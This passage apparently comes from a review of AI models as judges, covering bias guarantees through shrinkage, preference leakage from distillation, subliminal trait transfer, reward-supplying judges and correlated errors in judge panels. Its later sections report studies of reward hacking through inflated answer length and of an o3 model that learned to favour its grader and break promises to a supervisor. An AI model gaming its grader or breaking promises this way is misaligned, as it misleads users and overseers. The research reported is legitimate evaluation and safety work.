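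The proof in the appendix makes the reason clear. The difference between two published lists of scores is the change caused by the alteration plus the difference between two independent draws of noise. Noise therefore moves the lists further apart on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|M(D) - M(D')\|^2 = (\alpha\Delta^*)^2 + 2d\sigma^2$$

An evaluator who added no noise could use all of the tolerance and failure probability for the alterations, and the same inequality would allow a sensitivity of up to $\tau\sqrt{\delta}$, or 0.05, instead of 0.035. The noise is also very small. With 500 answers, the denominator of $\sigma_{\max}$ is about 35, so the noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.014 points, even for a judge with zero sensitivity.

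That leaves two ways to meet the guarantee, using a judge with low sensitivity or applying shrinkage. Shrinkage is always available, and according to the appendix, a small enough $\alpha$ makes any tolerance achievable.

### What shrinkage does to a biased ranking

In this invented example, a judge scores two models on a scale from 1 to 5. An unbiased judge would give model P an average of 4.0 and model Q an average of 3.5. Q formats all its answers in markdown, and the judge adds 0.8 points for this, so Q gets 4.3 and ranks first. The sensitivity to formatting is 0.8, so $\alpha$ has to be below 0.035/0.8, or about 0.044.

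| | Deserved score | Raw score | Shrunk towards 3 with α = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.040 |
| Model Q | 3.5 | 4.3 | 3.052 |

The bias is now 0.032 points, and the scores qualify for the guarantee. But the deserved gap has also shrunk, from 0.5 to 0.02, and the wrong model still ranks first. The permitted noise, averaged over 500 answers, is far too small to change the order.

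The tolerance also stops being a useful limit, because it applies to the shrunk scores. The original scale from 1 to 5 becomes 2.92 to 3.08. Replacing an excellent answer with a terrible one would move the score by 0.16, well within the tolerance of 0.5. In the original units, the tolerance is 0.5/0.04, or 12.5 points, on a scale that is 4 points wide.

Based on the published figures, the experiment seems to have needed roughly this much shrinkage. This table uses the shares of unexplained variance from *When Judgment Becomes Noise* and treats the resulting sensitivities as points on the 1-to-5 scale, with $\tau$ = 0.5 and $\delta$ = 0.01.

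| Judge | Unexplained variance | Schematic sensitivity | Largest α | Width of the shrunk scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | 0.51 | 0.069 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% | 0.67 | 0.053 | 0.21 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% | 0.72 | 0.049 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | up to 90.5% | 0.95 | 0.037 | 0.15 |

In every row, the entire scale is narrower than the tolerance. To combine several kinds of bias, the researchers took the root mean square of three sensitivities, which can be lower than the schematic sensitivity alone. But even if the other two were close to zero, GPT-4o-mini's combined sensitivity would be about 0.30 and its shrunk scale would be just under 0.5 points wide.

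The high correlations are therefore weak evidence that the method removes bias. Shrinking all scores towards one centre preserves their order and keeps their correlation with the originals at exactly 100%, so any loss presumably comes from the noise or from using different centres. If the original ranking was biased, a correlation of 99% means nearly all of the bias in the ranking remains. Shrinking multiplies real differences and inflated scores by the same number, so it can't distinguish them, although Feuer and colleagues interpret the near-perfect correlation for GPT-3.5 Turbo as a sign that the method can.

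They also mention OPT-125m, a very small model that scored close to the bottom with a narrow confidence interval. They say bias makes such extreme scores look more certain than they are, and call this false confidence. However, a model with 125 million parameters may just be very bad at difficult questions, and shrinkage raises its score whether or not bias caused the low score.

### A judge that never reacts

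When $\alpha = 0$, every answer gets the same score. A judge that already scored this way would have zero sensitivity, so it would qualify for any tolerance and failure probability without adjustment. Similarly, a judge that always declares a tie passes the tests for position, length and style bias. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues compare such a judge to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading.

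Real judges can be stable under irrelevant edits yet respond too little to edits that matter. Chen and colleagues asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and set the judges' thresholds so that at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same after irrelevant edits. An average of 94.5% did, but only 31.9% of verdicts changed when an edit made the claim stronger or broader. Such judges would score highly under a guarantee based only on stability.

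Feuer and colleagues suggest one alteration that makes this worse, which is to insert subtle errors into answers to measure "agreeableness", a judge's tendency to approve whatever it reads. A good judge should lower its score when an error is added, which would count as high sensitivity. An agreeable judge would overlook the error and get a low sensitivity, so the method would reward the fault that the alteration is supposed to detect.

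The schematic measure has a similar problem. It doesn't use altered copies, and it produces a ratio, whereas the theorem requires a distance between scores. The Arena-Hard-Auto prompt also instructs judges to consider how much each criterion matters for the subject. A judge that gives correctness more weight in mathematics than in creative writing is following that instruction, but the difference may appear as unexplained variance in a regression that uses one set of weights for all questions.

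### The case for making scores show their uncertainty

Feuer and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of shrinkage in their appendix, that it "attenuates variation in outputs", but they present the compressed scores as a more honest picture of what an unreliable judge can determine. The 2025 paper explains why they wanted this. Arena-Hard-Auto converts verdicts into Elo-style ratings, which produced a very stable ranking even when the judges' overall verdicts had little to do with their scores on the five criteria. Readers of the leaderboard would see precise positions with no sign of that mismatch.

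Compressed scores can also limit the damage when software acts on a score directly. Suppose an automated system publishes any text that scores above 4. If the judge is very sensitive to formatting, shrinking its scores towards 3 will keep them below the threshold, so formatting alone can no longer get a text published. The system will also reject good texts, but that may be right with a judge this unreliable. Feuer and colleagues have in mind automated feedback loops like this one, where nobody checks each verdict.

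The argument is weaker for comparing models. A leaderboard can rescale its axis, and then the compressed scores look the same as the original ones. Classical shrinkage estimators, which the appendix cites as relatives of the method, set the amount of shrinkage by estimating how much of the spread in the data is error. In this method, the amount depends largely on the tolerance the evaluator chooses. Publishing $\Delta^*$ and $\alpha$ next to the scores would convey the same uncertainty without compressing the scores, and readers need both numbers to interpret the guarantee.

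The method needs no human labels and works for scores as well as comparisons. It also covers every item, whereas *Trust or Escalate*, an earlier framework that guarantees agreement with people, abstains when the judge is unsure.

### One test set and the changes sampled

Feuer and colleagues limit the guarantee to one fixed test set and the kinds of change the evaluator sampled. The guarantee also covers unknown biases whose effect is no larger than the measured one, but an evaluator can't check the size of a bias that nobody has identified. They don't claim that the scores are accurate or comparable between judges.

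Combining several biases by their root mean square weakens the guarantee for each one. With three kinds of alteration, the largest sensitivity can reach 1.7 times the combined figure, and the failure probability for that kind can be 2% when the stated probability is 1%. The appendix includes a stricter option that covers every measured kind by using the largest sensitivity.

The definition also covers changes to only one answer at a time. Moving one score by half a point changes the average over 500 questions by 0.001. A model with a consistent style affects all 500 scores, and if each moves by half a point in the same direction, so does the average.

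The sensitivity is estimated from a sample. If an alteration moves the score by one point in one case out of 200, the true sensitivity is 0.07, twice the limit. But a sample of 100 altered copies would contain no such case about 61% of the time, and the judge would then appear perfectly stable. Feuer and colleagues recommend larger samples or a safety margin, and leave including this uncertainty in $\delta$ to future work.

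Self-preference is largely out of reach, because no altered copy can differ from the original only in who wrote it.

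## Preference leakage: when the evaluated model was trained on the judge's data

A judge can also favour another model's answers if that model was trained on the judge's text. Developers often train one model (the student) to imitate answers written by a strong model (the teacher), a practice known as distillation. If the teacher or a related model later judges the student, the answers it scores resemble its own. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named the resulting score inflation by analogy with data leakage, where test questions end up in a model's training data. They define preference leakage as a judge related to the teacher scoring the student higher than an unrelated judge of comparable ability would.

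### Three teachers that are also judges

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both teachers and judges. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. The researchers then fine-tuned two students, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers, producing three versions of each student that differed only in which teacher had written the training answers. They started from the pretrained base models because the chat versions might already have been trained on other models' output.

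The versions of each student then competed in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, with the teachers as judges. For each student, let $W_{\text{own}}$ be its win rate according to its own teacher and $W_{\text{other}}$ its win rate according to the rival's teacher. The leakage for that student is

$$\frac{W_{\text{own}} - \bar W}{\bar W}, \qquad \bar W = \frac{W_{\text{own}} + W_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

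and the preference leakage score of the pair is the average for the two students. If a student wins 60% of comparisons according to its own teacher and 40% according to the other, the average is 50% and the leakage is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. If the rival's figures are the same, the pair's score is also 20%.

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o and Gemini each compared a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers with one trained on Gemini's. The GPT-4o-trained model had a win rate of 55.1% when GPT-4o judged and 36.8% when Gemini judged, so each judge favored the model trained on its own answers. The leakage is 19.9% for the GPT-4o-trained model and 16.9% for the Gemini-trained one, which gives an average score of 18.4%.

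The table gives the average score over the two benchmarks. It includes three pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Li and colleagues added later.

| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
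| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

On Arena-Hard, the leakage scores were significantly above zero for GPT-4o with Gemini and for Llama with Gemini, but not for GPT-4o with Llama. The size of the scores is less certain than their direction, since rewording the judge's prompt raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral as the student, from 28.7% to 38.7%. The effect also appeared in Chinese, where a Qwen3 8B student averaged 32.1%, compared with 25.7% in English. Li and colleagues report that smaller students show more leakage, but the trend is weak. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the score was highest at 3 billion parameters (35.4%), and every student they tested, up to 14 billion, scored above 23% with GPT-4o and Gemini.

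Two pairs scored near zero even though GPT-4o and Llama each judged a student trained on its own answers, as the judges in the other pairs did. Being related to the student therefore isn't enough to produce a high score, but a score near zero doesn't rule out bias. The two judges may have similar tastes, or their students may write alike, so both judges could still overrate both students compared with a model trained on human writing. The score would then be zero because it compares the related judges only with each other.

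The score doesn't show which judge is biased either. If impartial graders gave GPT-4o's student 55%, the whole gap in the AlpacaEval example would come from Gemini's bias, and if they gave it 37%, the whole gap would come from GPT-4o's. Li and colleagues therefore had three people compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Measured against the majority verdict, Gemini showed the most bias toward its own students and Llama the least. This fits the results of Spiliopoulou and colleagues, who found family bias in GPT and Claude judges, which gave higher scores to other models from their own families, but not in Llama and Mistral judges.

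### Closer and more distant relatives

Preference leakage doesn't require the judge to be the teacher itself. Li and colleagues also tested judges less closely connected to the teacher, using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini families.

| Relation between judge and teacher | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Teacher learned from the judge, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
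| Teacher learned from the judge, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

Preference leakage can also pass through an intermediate model. One Mistral model was trained on answers from GPT-4o, the judge, and a second was trained on the first one's answers. The leakage was almost as large as with direct training, even though the second model was never trained on GPT-4o's own text. A developer who trains on data from an open model could therefore have a link to the judge without knowing it.

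The same-series judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, close relatives of the teachers, while the different-series judges were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The drop to 2.8% may partly reflect how weak the older two are. A judge that often picks at random moves every win rate towards 50%, which lowers the leakage score whatever the judge prefers. Li and colleagues' definition requires judges of comparable ability, so the figure is poor evidence that an older relative of the teacher is a safe judge.

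Real training sets usually mix several sources. To imitate this, the researchers kept only 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of a teacher's answers and replaced the rest with human-written text or answers from many other models. The leakage score rose with the teacher's share, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

The training method made a larger difference. The 23.6% came from ordinary fine-tuning, where the student imitates the teacher's text. In direct preference optimisation, a student that had first learned from human-written text produced two answers to each prompt, and the teacher only chose the better one. Training on those choices gave a score of 5.2%. Putting four of the teacher's answers in the student's prompt, with no training, gave −2.7%. Leakage seems to depend more on copying a judge's writing than on learning from its choices, although the preference training may have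 changed the student less.

### Why nobody notices

Much of the leakage appears to depend on style. Li and colleagues had Qwen3 8B rewrite the students' answers to remove one kind of feature at a time while keeping the meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, to 9.8% without the formatting and to 11.2% without the wording. For Llama and Gemini, it fell less, from 18.8% to between 14.5% and 18.2%. Rewriting also adds some of Qwen's own style to every answer, so these drops can't be attributed to single features with much confidence. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on programming and writing, where several different answers can be good.

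The judges were poor at recognizing answers from models trained on their data. When Li and colleagues asked them which of two answers came from such a model, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%. Li and colleagues describe this as close to guessing, which is fair for GPT-4o and Gemini. But Llama was wrong 70% of the time on a two-way choice, so it must have been responding to something in the text. When the judges saw only one answer, their accuracy was between 41% and 53%.

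BERT, a small language model trained to identify which of the three students had written an answer, was right 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The students' answers therefore carry clear traces of their teachers. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites similar findings by Wadhwa and colleagues for teachers that researchers could reach only through their outputs. But the classifier learned from labelled answers by each student. To build one, an outside evaluator needs examples from students of every likely teacher, and developers rarely disclose what they trained on. Telling the judge to ignore its own students' work is also unlikely to help if it can't identify that work.

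The evidence from real leaderboards is thin. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all used GPT-4 as the judge, and all three ranked models distilled from GPT models, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. Li and colleagues compared the rankings of 41 models on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. The three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, and a version of GPT-4 ranked one place higher. The paper concludes that leakage has a substantial effect on leaderboards. But the Vicuna models gained only four places in total, and any other difference between GPT-4 and human voters could account for that.

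### Traits passed through unrelated text

Stripping out style before judging may not remove a teacher model's influence, because experiments on "subliminal learning" suggest that generated text can also pass on the teacher's preferences in ways that no reader would notice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student model trained on the numbers sometimes named cats as its favourite animal, in replies like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

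Cloud and colleagues saw this with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and Qwen 2.5 7B, and other researchers reproduced it with Gemma 3 4B. It did not happen when the teacher and the student started from different base models, so it can't be the main explanation for Li and colleagues' results, where they trained Mistral on GPT-4o's output. It could still be the main explanation for bias when a developer trains a new model on its predecessor's output and then uses the predecessor as the judge.

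Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, repeated the experiment with ordinary prose. A teacher model told to love an animal paraphrased existing text without changing its meaning, and a student model learned from the paraphrases. The student's preference for the animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. Checking the content of training data can't reveal this kind of transfer.

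Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. That study covers only models with public weights, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure. The experiments also measured what the students said they liked, not whether a judge with the same preference would give them higher scores.

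### A trial of corrections

Li and colleagues tried five corrections on comparisons that people had already labelled. The judge was GPT-4, and the comparisons involved student models, which were trained on GPT-4's output. They measured error bias, which Wataoka and colleagues used for self-preference. Here it is the judge's error rate when people preferred the other answer minus its error rate when they preferred the student's, in percentage points.

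| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against self-preference | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One adjustment for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| Separate adjustments for different contexts | 7.3 |

The last two methods estimate the judge's bias from a held-out set of comparisons and then adjust its later preferences. Applying the same adjustment to every comparison made the bias worse, while estimating the adjustment from similar cases removed more than half of the bias. Multicalibration relies on the same idea.

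These figures are preliminary and have no confidence intervals, and the trial included no unrelated judge for comparison. The paper also describes the data in two different ways. If the appendix is right that the student's opponent in each pair was GPT-4 itself, the figures mix preference leakage with GPT-4's self-preference.

The successful method also requires knowing which answer came from a student of the judge, and that information isn't public for most commercial models. PPI++ avoids this problem if each evaluated model has its own human labels, but sharing one calibration set between a student and an unrelated model could enlarge the leakage, as in Fiedler's comparisons.

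### Later studies that found little

Preference leakage doesn't appear in every study that looks for it. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all the training data, and the judges included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. If Claude favoured models trained on Claude's text, its scores for both models should have risen relative to GPT's as the training set grew from 1,000 to 3,800 examples.

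Claude's lead over GPT on correctness, scored from 0 to 1, grew from 0.059 to 0.168 for the Qwen student but shrank from 0.200 to 0.148 for the Granite student. Across seven measures and two students, three of the 14 changes were clearly in the predicted direction, six were clearly in the opposite direction, and five were too small to show a clear direction. No measure showed the predicted change in both students. The study also found no sign that a Qwen judge or a Granite judge favoured the student from its own family.

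This is useful evidence against a large effect, but the test could miss an effect that stays the same as the training set grows. Even the smallest training set contained 900 Claude-written examples, and if that is enough to teach Claude's style, adding more wouldn't widen the gap. Claude gave higher marks than GPT for correctness in all six conditions, which could mean that Claude favoured the answers or just that GPT is stricter. The judge was also a newer model from the same family as the teacher, and Li and colleagues measured much less leakage in such cases than when the judge and teacher were the same model. The test used only 200 scenarios, and no dental expert graded the answers.

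Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, trained models to have different characters and had them score stories. A judge's character changed the scores it gave to identical stories, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Judges were also no better at recognising the character of a story's author when the author came from their own family. The models that wrote the stories hadn't been trained on the judge's text, so the result is more relevant to family bias than to preference leakage. It suggests that a common origin is a weak source of favouritism by itself. The 2.8% for different series would suggest the same, unless the weakness of those judges explains it.

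*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work in which judges favoured models that behave like them, regardless of who made those models. Similarity in behaviour might reconcile these results, because a model trained on 30,000 of a judge's answers would resemble the judge closely, while two models from the same company might not resemble each other.

### When the judge also supplies the reward

A model can also adapt to a judge without being trained on text the judge generated, if the judge's scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. In Li and colleagues' study, a single round of preference training caused little leakage, but reinforcement learning repeats the process many times.

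*Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (2026), which is unrelated to Soumik's trial, showed how much the choice of judge matters. Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen3 4B, on the same medical questions and rubrics but used different judges to supply the reward. The table shows results for 1,000 prompts from HealthBench.

| Judge during training | HealthBench score | Average length (characters) | Answers reaching 4,000 characters |
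|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.266 | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.310 | 3,016 | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.296 | 3,869 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.317 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.208 | 4,742 | 97.0% |

Answers grew longer under every judge, and nearly three times as long under gpt-oss-120b. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, penalizing length during training reduced the average answer to 1,815 characters and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314. The extra text had apparently increased the reward without improving the answers. Part of the harm from longer answers comes from the test itself, which cut them off at about 1,000 tokens.

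GPT-4o-mini also graded the final HealthBench answers, so it was the judge for one of these models in both training and evaluation. That model scored lower than the ones trained with Gemini and DeepSeek, which is reassuring, though it could still have had an advantage that the cut-off obscured. The results would have been easier to interpret if the final judge had played no part in training.

Other researchers use different judges for training and evaluation, or check the judge against people. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains models with one set of judges and evaluates them with a separate gold-standard judge. But the training judges had learned to imitate the gold-standard judge, so they are related to it in Li and colleagues' sense. A model that learned to score well with the training judges might also score well with the gold-standard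 judge for the same bad reasons.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used judges for both the reward and the final measurement of harmful behaviour. Its three authors rated 150 responses without seeing the judge's scores. The judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.786 against 0.807, where 1 is perfect agreement). But it rated some kinds of response as less harmful than they did, so the paper uses its scores only to track changes during training. This works only if the judge's leniency stays constant as the model learns. The agreement figure can't confirm that, because it pools responses from 11 models and many stages of training.

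### Learning what the grader wants

A model that gains reward by writing longer answers may have learned only that length raises its reward, without any notion of a judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests whether training can also teach a model to work out what its grader favors and act on that, which the researchers call reward-seeking. This is hard to observe because a model that serves the grader and a model that serves the user behave identically whenever the same response satisfies both.

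The researchers gave a model false beliefs about what its grader and OpenAI's leadership prefer, so that the two conflicted. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model follows only the leadership's preferences, the first copy should keep its promises more often than the second.

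The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

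The late version followed the grader, and its written reasoning often made the choice explicit. For other tasks the researchers measured the gap in log-odds, since a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move:

$$\Delta = \text{logit}\,R(\text{grader wants it, rival doesn't}) - \text{logit}\,R(\text{rival wants it, grader doesn't})$$

Here $R$ is how often the model shows a behaviour, and the rival is the user, the leadership or, as a control, EU law. By this measure, the gap for promises grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. Results were similar for harmless habits, such as a preference for double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models sided more with the grader as training went on, while their choices between two other authorities changed comparatively little.

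To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known authority, and on short Python tasks the method identified the right authority each time. The documents also had a side effect. In the early version, both sets made the model break fewer promises, probably because any text about promises draws attention to honesty. The size of the trend varied between evaluations, and the results cover coding tasks, not conversation. The grader in the documents was an automated system for scoring code, so the evidence about language model judges is indirect.

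A reward-seeking model would still cause problems for corrections that rely on a calibration set, because a model that learns which flaws its judge overlooks will produce more answers with those flaws. A judge that checks only whether the task was finished would pass most of the runs in which o3 broke its promise. A calibration set from early in training would understate how often the judge makes this mistake, so the evaluator would need new reference labels for the final model from people who check whether it kept its promise.

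## Panels of judges and the errors they share

A developer who doesn't trust any single judge can combine several from different companies, hoping that their biases cancel. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made the case for such panels. It compared a panel of three small, cheap judges (Command R from Cohere, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI) with GPT-4, then the usual judge.

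The panel agreed with human graders more than GPT-4 did on three sets of factual questions. The gap was largest on Natural Questions, where Cohen's kappa was 0.763 for the panel and 0.627 for GPT-4. The panel's errors also varied less across evaluated models, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. Running all three judges cost seven to eight times less than running GPT-4 Turbo.

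Part of GPT-4's deficit came from its prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel had little advantage over its best member, Haiku, which scored 0.749 alone on Natural Questions and did slightly better than the panel on another of the three datasets.

### The jury theorem

The argument for panels goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right 70% of the time and the voters' errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%, and the figure approaches 100% as the group grows. If the nine voters always make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single voter.

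Independence is hard to achieve. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors all respond to one body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors can't correct the verdict. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' independence is in basic tension with their competence. Language models may have the same problem, because developers train them on much of the same text, which is also the source of their competence.

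### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far the judges on a real panel were from being independent. The nine judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from seven model families. Their main task was language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" implies "A man is holding an instrument", but it neither implies nor contradicts "The man is a professional musician".

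Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets in ChaosNLI, where 100 people labeled each item, and counted the most common human label as correct. MNLI and SNLI use the task above, while the AlphaNLI task is to choose which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations.

For each judge, Kohli recorded a 1 for every error and a 0 for every correct verdict, then calculated the correlation between each pair of judges. On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.391. At that correlation, two judges that are each wrong on 30% of items would both be wrong on about 17% of items, compared with 9% if their errors were independent.

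A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys converts the average correlation $\bar\phi$ of $k$ judges into an effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Averaging nine independent votes would divide the variance of the error by nine, but averaging these nine divides it by only 2.18. Adding judges doesn't help much, because five of the nine already give the equivalent of 1.96 independent votes on average. If further judges had the same correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number would give only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

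The table also includes RewardBench, where the judges compare two answers. The last column comes from a simulation in which every judge keeps its own error rates but votes independently.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
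| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the panel scored 22 points lower than it would have if the judges' errors had been independent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looks, since 29 of the 319 unanimous verdicts were wrong.

The best single judge practically matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three datasets. This comparison slightly favours the single judge, because Kohli needed the correct answers to identify it. A developer without reference labels wouldn't know to pick Qwen3-32B for MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for SNLI. But weighting the panel's votes by each judge's accuracy, or estimating the judges' error rates from the pattern of votes, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

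Choosing judges from different companies didn't make them independent. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation only 0.047 higher than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all combined judges from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

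Taking several verdicts from one judge helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang and colleagues found error correlations above 0.94 between repeated runs of the same Qwen3 judge. For the smallest Qwen3 judge, going from one vote to five raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 48.2%. They recommend reporting how correlated a panel's errors are along with its size.

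### Hard items and disputed labels

Judges can make errors on the same items simply because the items are hard. To control for this, Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed on each item, sorted the items into three difficulty groups, and gave each simulated judge separate error rates for each group. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap, or 13.5% with ten groups. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which preserves the effect of difficulty but breaks any other link between judges. After shuffling, the average correlation was only 0.06.

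The control depends on how well human disagreement predicts what is hard for a model. A sentence could be obvious to people but hard for every current language model, and Kohli's method would count the resulting shared errors as dependence between the judges. For someone relying on the panel's verdict, it makes no difference whether the errors come from dependence or from difficulty that all the models share.

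A more serious problem is that some of the shared errors may be defensible. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the group where people disagreed most, and on 22 of them fewer than half of the people chose the "correct" label. But disputed labels can't fully explain the shared errors, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

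Kohli estimates that a panel of people would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, roughly twice as many as the models. The estimate uses ten simulated people, and by the same formula nine would have about 3.9 to 5.5. The comparison also favors people, because other people supply the reference labels. If nearly everyone misreads a sentence in the same way, that misreading becomes the reference label and isn't counted as an error, whereas a misreading shared by all the models counts against each of them.

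Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the test with 32 mostly newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. By Kohli's measure, the panels had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. Other definitions give higher numbers. The 32 judges together reproduce how opinion divides among the 100 people about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people do.

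Language inference is a convenient way to measure shared errors, but it differs from grading because the judge picks from a few labels for a few short sentences, with no long answers to assess and no authors to favour. RewardBench is closer to grading and gave a similar result. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined graded scores and also found a similar result. The median of several judges didn't clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven sets of items.

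None of these experiments shows how much shared errors distort a ranking of models. That depends on whether the judges' errors resemble one model's errors more than another's.

### Judges that share the evaluated model's mistakes

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Counting only these cases avoids treating two accurate models as similar just because both are usually right. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

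Models from the same company agreed more often, but accuracy had a larger effect. In a regression on HELM data, a shared company added about 2 points to the rate of agreement. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. The most accurate models, which a developer would most want as judges on a panel, are therefore also the most likely to make the same mistakes.

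In an invented example, a judge grades a model's answers to 100 four-option questions by comparing them with its own. The judge is right on 80 and the model on 60, with both right on 55 and both wrong on 15. If their wrong answers match only by chance, the judge wrongly passes 5 of those 15. The model's score is then 55 + 5 = 60, which happens to be correct. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the judge wrongly passes 9, and the score rises to 64. At 97%, the rate for two Llama models on HELM, the score would be almost 70. When Kim and colleagues used HELM models as judges, each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and to underrate more accurate ones.

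Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges also favour similar models when they grade free-text answers. Their measure of similarity, called CAPA, takes the rate at which two models give the same answer and adjusts it for the agreement expected from their accuracy:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

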